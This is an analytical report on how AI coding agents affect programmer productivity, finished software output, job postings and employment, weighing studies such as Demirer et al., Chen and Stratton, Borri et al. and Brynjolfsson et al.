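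The two groups also differ greatly in pay and education. The exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed, who include cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Anything that slowed office hiring after 2022 but not restaurant hiring would look like an effect of AI. The exposed group also includes customer service representatives and financial analysts, so the 14 percent is not an estimate for programmers alone.

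### Where the scores disagree

Crane and Soto checked whether the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues identify the same jobs as the usage data in the first Economic Index. For each measure, they marked the most exposed occupations, covering about 20 percent of US private employment. Occupations in the top group on both measures accounted for 10.0 percent of employment, while 9.9 percent was in the top group only on the ratings and 8.8 percent only on the usage data. The overlap would be about 3.7 percent if the measures were unrelated, so they are related, but switching from one to the other replaces about half of the workers classified as highly exposed.

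Programmers are an exception, with more than 98 percent of coder employment in the top group on either measure. The measures agree partly because Crane and Soto chose to study coders after seeing the usage data, but the ratings independently place coders in the top group. For a study of programmers, the choice of measure therefore matters mainly because it determines which workers they are compared with.

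Both measures find that coders are highly exposed, but their exact scores are less certain because both depend on O*NET's descriptions of jobs. O*NET's task list for software developers includes little coding, so a rating of those tasks mostly measures how much AI helps with design and meetings. When a developer asks Claude to write code, the best match may be a task that O*NET lists under another occupation, so some of the difference in exposure between programmers and developers may come from how O*NET divides the work. The list also misses new work, such as supervising agents, until someone adds it.

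Usage data also cover only one company's customers. Crane and Soto cite a study of ChatGPT in which 4.2 percent of consumers' prompts between 2024 and 2025 concerned programming, compared with more than a third on Claude. They suspect that people use ChatGPT more for personal purposes. Whatever the reason, Claude's figures don't represent AI use in general. They also don't show who is asking. Handa and colleagues point out that a question about nutrition could come from a dietitian or from someone planning dinner, and a request for code need not come from a programmer.

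### Does an automated conversation replace a programmer?

Some economists treat AI use labeled as automation as a sign that AI is substituting for labor. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do so in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, and they find that young workers' employment falls where AI use is mostly automation. They have replaced Anthropic's word "augmentation" with "complementary usage", because growth theory uses "labor-augmenting" differently, for technology that multiplies effective labor.

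There is a good case that the label captures task replacement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, in which Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about execution, such as which files to change and what code to write. Programmers used to make those decisions themselves. When a company's software sends Claude a task through the API, there may be no person involved.

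Task replacement does not establish that employers want fewer programmers, though, and the same sessions also contain evidence that agents complement human skill. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. People who knew more about the problem also got more from the agent. Each prompt set off about 12 actions in experts' sessions and five in novices'. Novices' sessions ended in success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

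That knowledge need not be about programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Claude Code may therefore complement an understanding of the problem while substituting for the ability to write code, which would help some programmers and hurt others. This evidence is weakened because Claude judged both expertise and success from transcripts, and because the study left out sessions that run without a person, where substitution is most likely.

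The larger difficulty is that a conversation doesn't show what would have happened without the AI. If an accountant asks Claude to write a script, the conversation counts as automated coding whether the accountant would otherwise have paid a programmer, done the work by hand or gone without. Conversely, if a programmer works through a bug with Claude and finishes in half the time, the conversation counts as augmentation, even though the employer may then need fewer programmers.

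Small differences in the data can also change a task's label. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) labels each O*NET task as automation or augmentation, whichever is more common among its conversations. One task was labeled augmentation by 48.2 percent to 47.9 percent, so a handful of conversations could have reversed the result. Agents make the label even harder to interpret. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so a programmer who directs the whole job may not appear in most of the records. Automation's share of API traffic fell in the same months that Claude Code's API traffic grew, which suggests that the label depends more on the form of the requests than on how much work people hand over.

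Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their Claude sessions. Those who automated most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, but Anthropic cannot rule out that enthusiasts delegate more. Most respondents already had jobs. Over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60 percent, but this question does not cover people whom firms never hired, since they are not anyone's colleagues.

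## Does faster coding lead to more finished software?

Data on the tasks people give to agents cannot show whether agents save labor, because a firm might write far more code and still finish no more software. If output per programmer stays the same, agents have replaced some tasks but not much labor. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a productivity gain on one task that reaches finished output.

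The share of time programmers spend coding limits how much more software they can finish by coding faster. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a programmer's time and the rest goes to design, meetings, testing and review. If agents cut coding time to zero and each program still needed as much of the other work, it would take 0.7 times as long to make. A programmer could then finish 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much, a gain of 43 percent. If agents only halved coding time, the programmer could finish 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18 times as much, a gain of 18 percent.

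The limit depends on how much of programmers' time goes to coding. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a 2019 paper that found figures from 9 to 61 percent in earlier studies. If coding took no time, output per person would rise by at most 10 percent at the low end and 156 percent at the high end. The gain is smaller if programmers spend time checking the agents' code, and it can exceed the limit if agents also help with testing or review. Researchers therefore need to measure finished output directly.

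### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues compared coding activity with finished software for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on GitHub Copilot use to study three kinds of tool. Autocomplete, Copilot's only feature in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, work alone and return a finished set of changes. The results for agents cover February to December 2025, so they include only the start of the rapid growth in agent use.

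Programmers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, which can make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had a similar record over the previous 12 weeks and was active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI in 2025 may use it privately. They ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. Buying a GitHub Pro subscription had no lasting effect on activity, but developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still about 23 percent more active months later. Docker may itself raise productivity, so they treat 23 percent as the most that busy periods could add to their estimates for AI.

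Developers save changes to their code in bundles called commits. They then open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. From time to time they publish a numbered version, called a release. The effect of AI mostly shrinks from commits to pull requests to releases.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
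| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

*Average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column counts only work that the agents did themselves, and they cannot publish releases.*

Adding up the gains from the three tools gives about 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases, so the percentage increase in releases is about a sixth of the increase in commits.

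The 180 percent probably overstates the gain for professional programmers. It is the average of developers' percentage changes, so people who write little code count as much as people who write a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but total commits rise by only 11 percent. With interactive agents, commits rose 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and 62 percent among the most active quarter.

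The figure for releases is uncertain too. Most developers in the study had published no release in the weeks before adoption, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave them out of this estimate. Releases rose 29 percent among Claude Code users, but the estimates for Codex and for Copilot's interactive agent were close to zero. Counting releases would also miss growth if each new version contained more features than before. The data cover only public projects, which leaves out most software that companies write for customers or for themselves.

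More new software is reaching app stores. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month. Yet judging by ratings or downloads, people used each month's new apps no more than before in the first three months after release. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent during 2025. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are worse or people have limited time to find and try new ones. Either way, apps that few people use are unlikely to earn enough to employ many programmers.

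### What the elasticity of 0.25 measures

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. At each stage, programmers combine the output of the stage before with their own effort, for instance when they review code and fit it into a project. The elasticity of substitution describes how far more code can make up for a shortage of that effort. An elasticity of 0.25 means that it can do so only slightly. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

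(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that, for small changes, 1 percent more code raises the next stage's output by 0.75 percent. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent, so A is 3.28 and the formula predicts 54 percent more files changed, compared with a measured 51 percent. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives 9 percent more releases, close to the measured 10 percent. If the amount of code grew without limit, A^(−3) would fall to zero, the number of files changed would rise by 59 percent and releases would rise by only about 9.5 percent. In this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gains possible from writing code faster. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, which fits the model only if they also help with the work after writing code.

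The estimate of 0.25 has a narrow basis. Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to fit the 2022 autocomplete results, assuming that both are the same at every stage and that programmers do not shift their time between stages. They did not estimate the elasticity from the agent results, because agents help at several stages at once.

It also does not measure how readily employers would replace programmers with agents if agents became cheaper, because the estimate uses no data on prices, pay or hiring. Hamermesh's rule needs that elasticity. Putting 0.25 into the rule, as in the example of a 10 percent price cut, shows what would happen if agents were hard to swap for programmers, but it is not evidence that they are.

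### Output and jobs inside firms

Employers care about software that their customers or staff can use, so data from inside firms are more relevant to the question of jobs. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. Their data run from January 2021 to March 2026 and cover about 300 million events, including code changes, meetings and entries in Jira, where teams list tasks and mark them as done. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on security checks, legal approval and small trials, whose length has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. This is plausible, but better-run firms might both finish those steps sooner and improve for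 other reasons.

Coding assistants had small effects, and only the 9 percent rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, and all three increases were statistically significant. These gains are smaller than the ones on GitHub, probably in part because Chen and Stratton count everyone at an adopting firm, including people who do not use the tools.

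Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting the Jira tasks and "epics" that teams completed. A task is complete once its code is in use, and an epic is a whole project or feature. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither change was statistically significant, and Chen and Stratton can rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. So at most about half of the 23 percent gain in pull requests led to more finished output, and possibly none of it did. Tasks did not get larger either, judging by a machine-learning estimate of how long each would take an engineer.

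They trace the lost gains to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Agents seem to have given reviewers more code, and code that needed more work. Output could also have stayed flat because managers had not planned additional projects, but that would not explain the slower reviews.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents. They can rule out a decline of more than 2.9 percent for all staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles, but only a decline of more than 13.8 percent for engineers, counted by activity on Jellyfish. A firm with 1,000 staff, including 200 engineers, could lose 27 engineers without contradicting either result. Engineering employment at these firms could also fall behind by 3 percentage points a year, Crane and Soto's estimate for coders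 nationally, for more than four years before the gap exceeded 13.8 percent. The study therefore makes very large cuts unlikely but cannot rule out the slowdown that Crane and Soto report.

#### A company that automated much of its review

A firm can try to get around the bottleneck by having machines review code as well. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged into the company's code within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor, an AI code editor, and Claude Code. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

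It is less clear how much of this increase AI caused. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised developers' output to 1.46 times its earlier level, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may have caused some of that too. Two other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

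The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues did not measure what the added code accomplished. A merged pull request is also not yet a finished product, and the firms Chen and Stratton studied merged more code without finishing many more tasks.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 percent before the change to 68 percent afterward, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not undo changes more often, which is some evidence that quality held up, but that measure misses security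 problems and code that will be hard to maintain. Some of the labor that AI saved at this company was time people used to spend checking each other's work. The number of people opening pull requests still grew by roughly half, judging by the rise in total and per-person output.

### Output per developer across the industry

Bessen's figures for the whole US software industry show a much smaller change. Annual growth in output per developer rose from 3.9 to 6.0 percent after 2022, which left it about 6 percent higher after three years than it would have been at the old rate (1.060³ ÷ 1.039³ = 1.06). Agents were not yet common for most of those three years.

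The figure depends on how well statisticians measure software prices. If software improves while its price stays the same, the real price has fallen, and statisticians who miss the improvement will understate output. Output per developer would also rise if software companies sold more copies of existing programs, which takes little extra programming.

Other technologies raised output per developer before AI did. According to Bessen, output per developer rose 150 percent from 2003 to 2025, helped by automated testing, cloud computing and free open-source code, without reducing the number of developers.

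### Will deciding and reviewing remain human work?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect coding speedups to keep producing much smaller gains in finished software. They describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which programmers decide what to build, write it, and then test it and take responsibility for it. AI has already sped up most of the writing, so in their view even instant and perfect code would change little.

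Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI will not by itself automate the other two layers. Deciding what to build means weighing users' needs, the market and the organization's priorities. Once AI can make a decision well, competitors can use it too, so that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage and people move on to harder ones. Delivering software requires someone to answer for its failures, and laws and professional norms can require that person to be a human even if AI becomes reliable. They therefore expect cheaper software to raise demand for software engineers. For that to happen, customers must buy much more software as its price falls.

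The argument gives good reasons to think some people will keep deciding and reviewing, but it does not show how many. One person can be legally responsible for far more code than they could read closely. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Firms might accept that kind of review for much of their software, and the law would then still require a human but few hours of human work.

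Agents are also taking on more of the code review. *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent. The figures don't measure how much human time this saves, and a reviewer who reads the agent's comments and then checks the code anyway may save none.

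#### Longer tasks

Agents also complete longer pieces of work than they did when many of these studies began. The best-known early evidence against large gains came from METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do. In its randomized trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In a 2025 post on science communication, METR said it had worried that people would take this to mean that AI tools were generally not useful. Research by He and colleagues offers a reason the result might not apply everywhere, since METR's developers worked on mature projects. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022 but only by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones.

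METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, and new participants in 4 percent less, according to figures quoted in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero. The new trial probably left out the people and tasks that AI helps most, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and some kept certain tasks out of the study. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models probably speed developers up substantially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

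OpenAI gives agents longer tasks in its own research. On September 6, 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of building a "research intern", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. eWeek also reports 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday at OpenAI. That figure measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

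The time such agents save depends heavily on how often they succeed, because someone has to check failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose each of 100 tasks would take a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. At a 25 percent success rate, the agents save 75 hours of work but need 50 hours of checking, a net saving of 25 hours. At 50 percent, they save 150 hours and need the same 50 hours of checking, so the net saving is 100 hours, four times as much.

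Even with bottlenecks, very large gains in coding speed could substantially increase output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of researchers at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate. If each project needed a fixed amount of other work, faster coding alone could double output only if coding had taken at least half of the researchers' time. A doubling is therefore more plausible in jobs that involve a lot of coding, or where agents also help with other work.

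## What do job postings show?

If agents reduce the demand for programmers, programming job postings should fall before programmer employment does. A firm can take down an advertisement in a day, but its headcount falls only as people leave. In the earlier example, a firm that halved its hiring shrank by only 5 percent in a year. Postings also appear daily and list the skills and experience that employers want. Their main weakness is that they measure an intention to hire, which employers can quickly abandon.

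Most of the US data come from two companies, Indeed and Lightcast. Indeed counts the advertisements on its own job site at a given time. Its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, turns the count into an index that equals 100 on February 1, 2020, just before the pandemic. Lightcast collects advertisements from company career pages and job boards, removes duplicates and records the day each one first appeared.

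Indeed counts open postings, while Lightcast counts new ones, so the two measures can move differently. Suppose employers post 100 new jobs a month and each posting stays up for a month, so about 100 are open at any time. If jobs start taking six weeks to fill, about 150 postings will be open. Indeed's index then rises by half, although Lightcast still counts 100 new postings a month.

### The boom, the fall and the partial recovery

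Software job postings on Indeed more than doubled by 2022 and then fell to about two-thirds of their pre-pandemic level. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), no other field had as large a boom or bust. The daily values below for 2025 and 2026 come from FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, and the June figure comes from Indeed Hiring Lab.

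| Date | Software development postings (February 1, 2020 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2022 peak | more than 200 |
| February 7, 2025 | 66.0 |
| December 5, 2025 | 67.4 |
| May 1, 2026 | 72.1 |
| June 2026 | about 73 |

Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings fell most from May 2022 to May 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it notes that those declines began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have started them. One rival explanation is higher interest rates, which the Federal Reserve started raising in spring 2022. AI may still have deepened the declines later.

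The recovery in software postings roughly coincides with the arrival of agents. Between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, software postings rose almost 15 percent while US postings overall fell 7 percent. Indeed's Hiring Lab calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored" but also warns that correlation does not imply causation.

The 15 percent rise depends on the starting date. Software postings were still falling in February 2025, so the rise is only about 10 percent when measured from February 7. Nearly half of the rise since Claude Code's launch had happened by early December 2025, when agents were only starting to spread, so agents probably do not explain all of it. The index has regained only about 10 of the more than 130 points it lost from its peak.

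From May 2025 to May 2026, job postings generally rebounded most in the occupations most exposed to AI, reversing the earlier pattern. This would happen if AI augmented workers, but also if employers hired too many people in the boom and then cut back too far, because the occupations that fell furthest would have the most room to recover. The software share of postings has also been rising in most of the large economies that Indeed Hiring Lab tracks, though not in Germany or France, so a purely American cause is unlikely. A worldwide recovery in technology spending would explain the rise just as well as AI would.

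More recent gains are harder to attribute to agents because the whole job market has improved. *Economic expansions don't die of old age; they're murdered* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Indeed's index for all jobs rose year over year in September 2026 for the first time since 2022, and that software development was among the fields that contributed to the growth. The government's count of job openings reached 7.7 million in October, the most since May 2024 (Inside INdiana Business, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*, 2026).

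### Senior and entry-level posts

Total postings can hide a shift in demand from junior to senior workers. Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report* (2025) covers a wider group of technology jobs, including IT operations and mathematics. By July 2025, postings for senior and manager titles were 19 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for standard and junior titles were 34 percent below theirs.

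Senior postings appear to have grown only slightly faster than other software postings during the recovery. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that they accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, but they also made up 69.3 percent of all software postings in the first quarter of 2026. Suppose there were 100 software postings, 69 of them senior, and the total rose by 14, in line with the 14 percent annual growth that Fortune (2026) reports for April. If senior postings made up 71 percent of that increase, they rose from 69 to 79, or 14 percent, while the others rose from 31 to 35, or 13 percent.

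Employers seem to have increased senior and other software postings at nearly the same rate, if Indeed defines "senior" the same way in both figures. The other postings include both mid-level and entry-level jobs, so entry-level postings could still have fallen.

The split is clearer across all US occupations. In July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab reported that senior postings had risen 13.5 percent since January 2025, while mid-level postings had fallen 6.7 percent and entry-level postings 6.3 percent. By November, according to Gioino, senior postings were up 19.2 percent and the other two groups were down about 4 percent each. Almost half of all US postings are entry-level and only about 14 percent are senior, so these figures mostly describe other kinds of work and are a poor guide to programming.

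### Companies whose share prices follow agent use

An index of job postings for an occupation reflects every reason employers have to hire more or less. Borri and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of agents by comparing companies according to how closely their share prices follow agent use.

They began with the weekly growth of agentic tokens on OpenRouter. For each company listed on the US stock market, they then estimated

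r = a + β × F + c × m

where r is the return on the company's shares that week, F is the growth of agentic tokens and m is the return on the whole stock market, with both returns measured above the interest on safe short-term debt. The number β is the company's "agentic beta". It measures how much the shares tend to gain in weeks when agent use grows quickly, after allowing for the market. For example, a typical weekly swing in F is 36 percentage points. If a company's shares tend to gain an extra 0.5 percent when F is 36 points higher, its beta is 0.5 ÷ 36, or about 0.014.

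Borri and colleagues re-estimated the betas each month from the latest 26 weeks of data. They matched the companies and their subsidiaries to Lightcast's records for January 2022 to July 2026. This gave them 1,784 companies with 34.8 million postings, about 18 percent of Lightcast's US total. For each company and month, they compared average monthly postings over the next three, six or nine months with the average over the latest three.

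Companies with higher betas later had lower growth in job postings. After controlling for industry, company size, profitability and other characteristics, Borri and colleagues found that postings grew 2.11 percent more slowly over six months at companies whose beta was one standard deviation higher. Over nine months the difference was 3.20 percent. The 0.87 percent difference over three months was not statistically significant.

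A company might plan job cuts that raise its share price and reduce its postings, even if it never uses agents. To limit this problem, Borri and colleagues also ran an event study, which follows outcomes before and after a particular date. They took each company's beta from September 26, 2025, three days before the release of Claude Code 2.0, and held it fixed. They compared postings after the release with postings from July to September. A beta one standard deviation higher was associated with 4.73 percent lower posting growth over six months and 4.33 percent lower growth over nine.

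Postings at the most exposed companies fell less over nine months than over six. Over six months, average postings fell by about 6 percent in the quartile of companies with the highest betas and rose by about 1 percent in the quartile with the lowest. Over nine months, they were down about 1 percent in the high-beta group and up about 7 percent in the low-beta group. Much of the nine-month gap therefore came from a recovery in postings at low-beta companies that high-beta companies did not match.

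The gap was mostly in jobs below senior level. The table shows how much six-month posting growth changes when beta is one standard deviation higher, after also controlling for how closely each company's share price follows AI use in general.

| Type of posting | Change in posting growth | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4% | No |
| All other titles | −4.5% | Yes |
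| Six or more years' experience required | +1.5% | No |
| Zero to five years required | −4.9% | Yes |
| Junior titles | −5.0% | Yes |
| All titles except junior | −3.7% | Yes |

Senior postings differed from the rest by a statistically significant amount, but junior postings did not, so mid-level jobs seem to have suffered along with junior ones. Postings that ask applicants to use AI tools barely changed, while the rest grew 5.2 percent more slowly. This difference is significant only at the 10 percent level.

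The study covers all occupations, not only programmers. Consumer goods and retail companies account for about 41 percent of the postings. The effect was largest in health care, where a one-standard-deviation increase in beta was associated with 6.7 percent lower posting growth after the release. Among high-technology and telecommunications companies, the estimate was small and statistically insignificant. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether agents reduce the demand for programmers.

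### Does the beta measure exposure to agents?

A high beta means that investors seem to expect a company to gain from agents. It does not measure how much of the company's work agents could do. If agents threaten a software company's products, its shares should fall when agent use surges, so its beta would be low even though agents affect it strongly. Borri and colleagues found that companies investors expect to gain post fewer new jobs than those they expect to lose or see little change. Labor saving would explain this, because a company that needs fewer people for the same output becomes more profitable.

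Borri and colleagues checked the beta against what companies disclose. In an average six-month period, 5.5 percent of companies mentioned AI agents in their regulatory filings. Companies with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to do so, and the increase was similar for calls with investors. The beta carries only a little information about agents, since the beta and the calendar month together account for less than 1 percent of the variation in which companies mention them. A company can also mention agents without using them.

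The token data are another weak point. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's token use, and its records leave out people who use an agent directly through the agent's maker. The small share would not matter if agent use on OpenRouter rose and fell with agent use everywhere, but it may not. On OpenRouter, weekly growth in agent use of closed models, which only their makers can run, was almost unrelated to growth in agent use of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The correlation was 0.04, where 1 would mean that they moved in step. A worldwide surge in adoption should have raised both, so many of the weekly swings may come from a few customers or models.

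Only the growth of closed models predicts job postings. Borri and colleagues conclude that companies respond to the most capable models, which are closed. That is plausible, and random errors in the betas would normally shrink the estimated effect, not create one. But with only 26 weeks of data, a beta can also reflect other events by coincidence.

Trade policy is one possible explanation. The September betas use the 26 weeks that began on March 31, 2025, two days before the US government announced sweeping tariffs and share prices swung sharply. The method removes movements of the whole market but not differences in how companies respond to tariffs. If the companies that tariffs hurt happened to have high betas, tariffs could have reduced their postings that autumn. Consumer durables, the industry with the highest average beta, includes goods such as cars and appliances that tariffs affect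 directly. Comparing companies within the same industry removes some of this influence, but they can still differ in how much they import.

Borri and colleagues found no significant gap before the release, but their monthly estimates are imprecise. In October 2025, the first month after the release, the margin of error was about 4 percentage points either way. If it was similar in the earlier months, the test could easily miss a real gap of 3 or 4 points in any one of them.

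The kinds of jobs affected raise further doubts about whether agents caused the slowdown. Agents work on computers, so they should reduce postings for office work more than for physical work. Yet the estimated effect after the release was 2.8 percent for production and transport occupations and 2.3 percent for management and professional ones. The exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and of Anthropic also did not predict which postings would slow most. Borri and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the effect is widespread. Companies could use savings from agents to reorganize all their work, but a shock unrelated to agents would also affect warehouses and factories.

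Some checks favor agents as the explanation. The result holds when Borri and colleagues estimate the betas over 20 to 34 weeks or use other standard models of share prices. Growth in tokens from responses that did not call a tool does not predict postings, and neither does a broad measure of AI use once the agentic beta is included. If the betas reflected only investors' general enthusiasm for AI, the broad measure should have predicted postings about as well. The study makes a good case that companies with high agentic betas advertised fewer jobs, but a weaker case that agents caused the difference.

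### Why postings can mislead

Even a perfect count of job postings would not measure hiring, because employers do not fill every job they advertise. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) compares two private data sets on software engineers. Open engineering jobs at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide rose 44 percent from January 2024, while US hiring of engineers fell 17 percent. Companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the US from May 2025 to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired at the peak in 2022.

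If the two sources covered the same employers, there would now be about 73 percent more openings for each hire (1.44 ÷ 0.83 = 1.73). Rachitsky takes this to mean good engineers have become harder to find. Employers might also be leaving ads up longer or advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Whatever the cause, the recovery in postings on Indeed may not mean that firms are hiring more programmers.

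The two sources also show recent demand moving in different directions. Rachitsky finds that engineering openings grew only 2.5 percent over the past year and have fallen since March 2026, while software postings on Indeed were still growing in September. Rachitsky counts openings at technology companies, while Indeed covers employers of every kind, so the growth on Indeed may come from banks, manufacturers and other firms outside the technology industry.

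Generative AI can also increase the number of job advertisements without increasing demand, because it makes them easier to write. A manager who is unsure whether to hire might once have not bothered to draft an advertisement, but AI can now produce a draft in minutes. If many managers post advertisements while still unsure, the number of postings overstates demand, and by more as AI use spreads. This would hide some replacement of programmers by AI and could explain part of the recovery in software postings.

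One advertisement can also cover many hires. A company that recruits 50 graduates a year may publish a single advertisement for all of them. If it cuts the intake to 10, the number of postings does not change. Senior jobs are more likely to be advertised individually, so posting counts probably understate a fall in junior hiring more than a fall in senior hiring. Companies also fill some jobs without advertising, for example by offering permanent posts to interns.

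Job titles and descriptions change too. More than 47 percent of software postings on Indeed now mention AI, according to Fortune, and 37 percent of the recent increase came from jobs with AI in the title. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that postings with and without a mention of AI have diverged since mid-2023, but relabeling alone could produce this pattern. Suppose employers post 100 software jobs, 20 of which mention AI, and a year later post the same 100 jobs but mention AI in 47. Postings that mention AI have risen by 135 percent and the others have fallen by 34 percent, although employers want as many programmers as before.

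Entry-level postings can fall even if a firm hires the same number of people, because the firm may start asking for two years' experience in a job it used to offer to beginners. This is a loss for beginners, but it does not mean that the firm needs fewer programmers. Firms can also raise their requirements when many people are looking for work, whether or not they use AI. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, cite evidence from job postings of weaker demand for junior software workers, but caution that postings respond to general hiring conditions as well as to AI.

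## What do employment records show, and what else could explain them?

Payroll records and government surveys count people who have jobs, while a job posting shows only that an employer is considering hiring. These counts show no collapse in the number of US programmers. But since 2022, employment has weakened for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and coder employment has grown more slowly. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI, because interest rates, technology companies' hiring plans and the tax treatment of software development also changed in 2022.

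### Young workers in payroll records

The most widely discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into fifths by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, then tracked employment by age within each fifth. The fifths contain similar numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth had 38.3 percent of workers and the least exposed had 6.4 percent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which use a similar sample.

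Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize the records in six facts:

1. There are no widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
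3. The gap has widened, from 15 percent in July 2025.
4. The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022 the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.
5. Young workers' employment has fallen where people use Claude mostly to automate tasks. Where people mostly work together with Claude, employment is flat or rising.
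6. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

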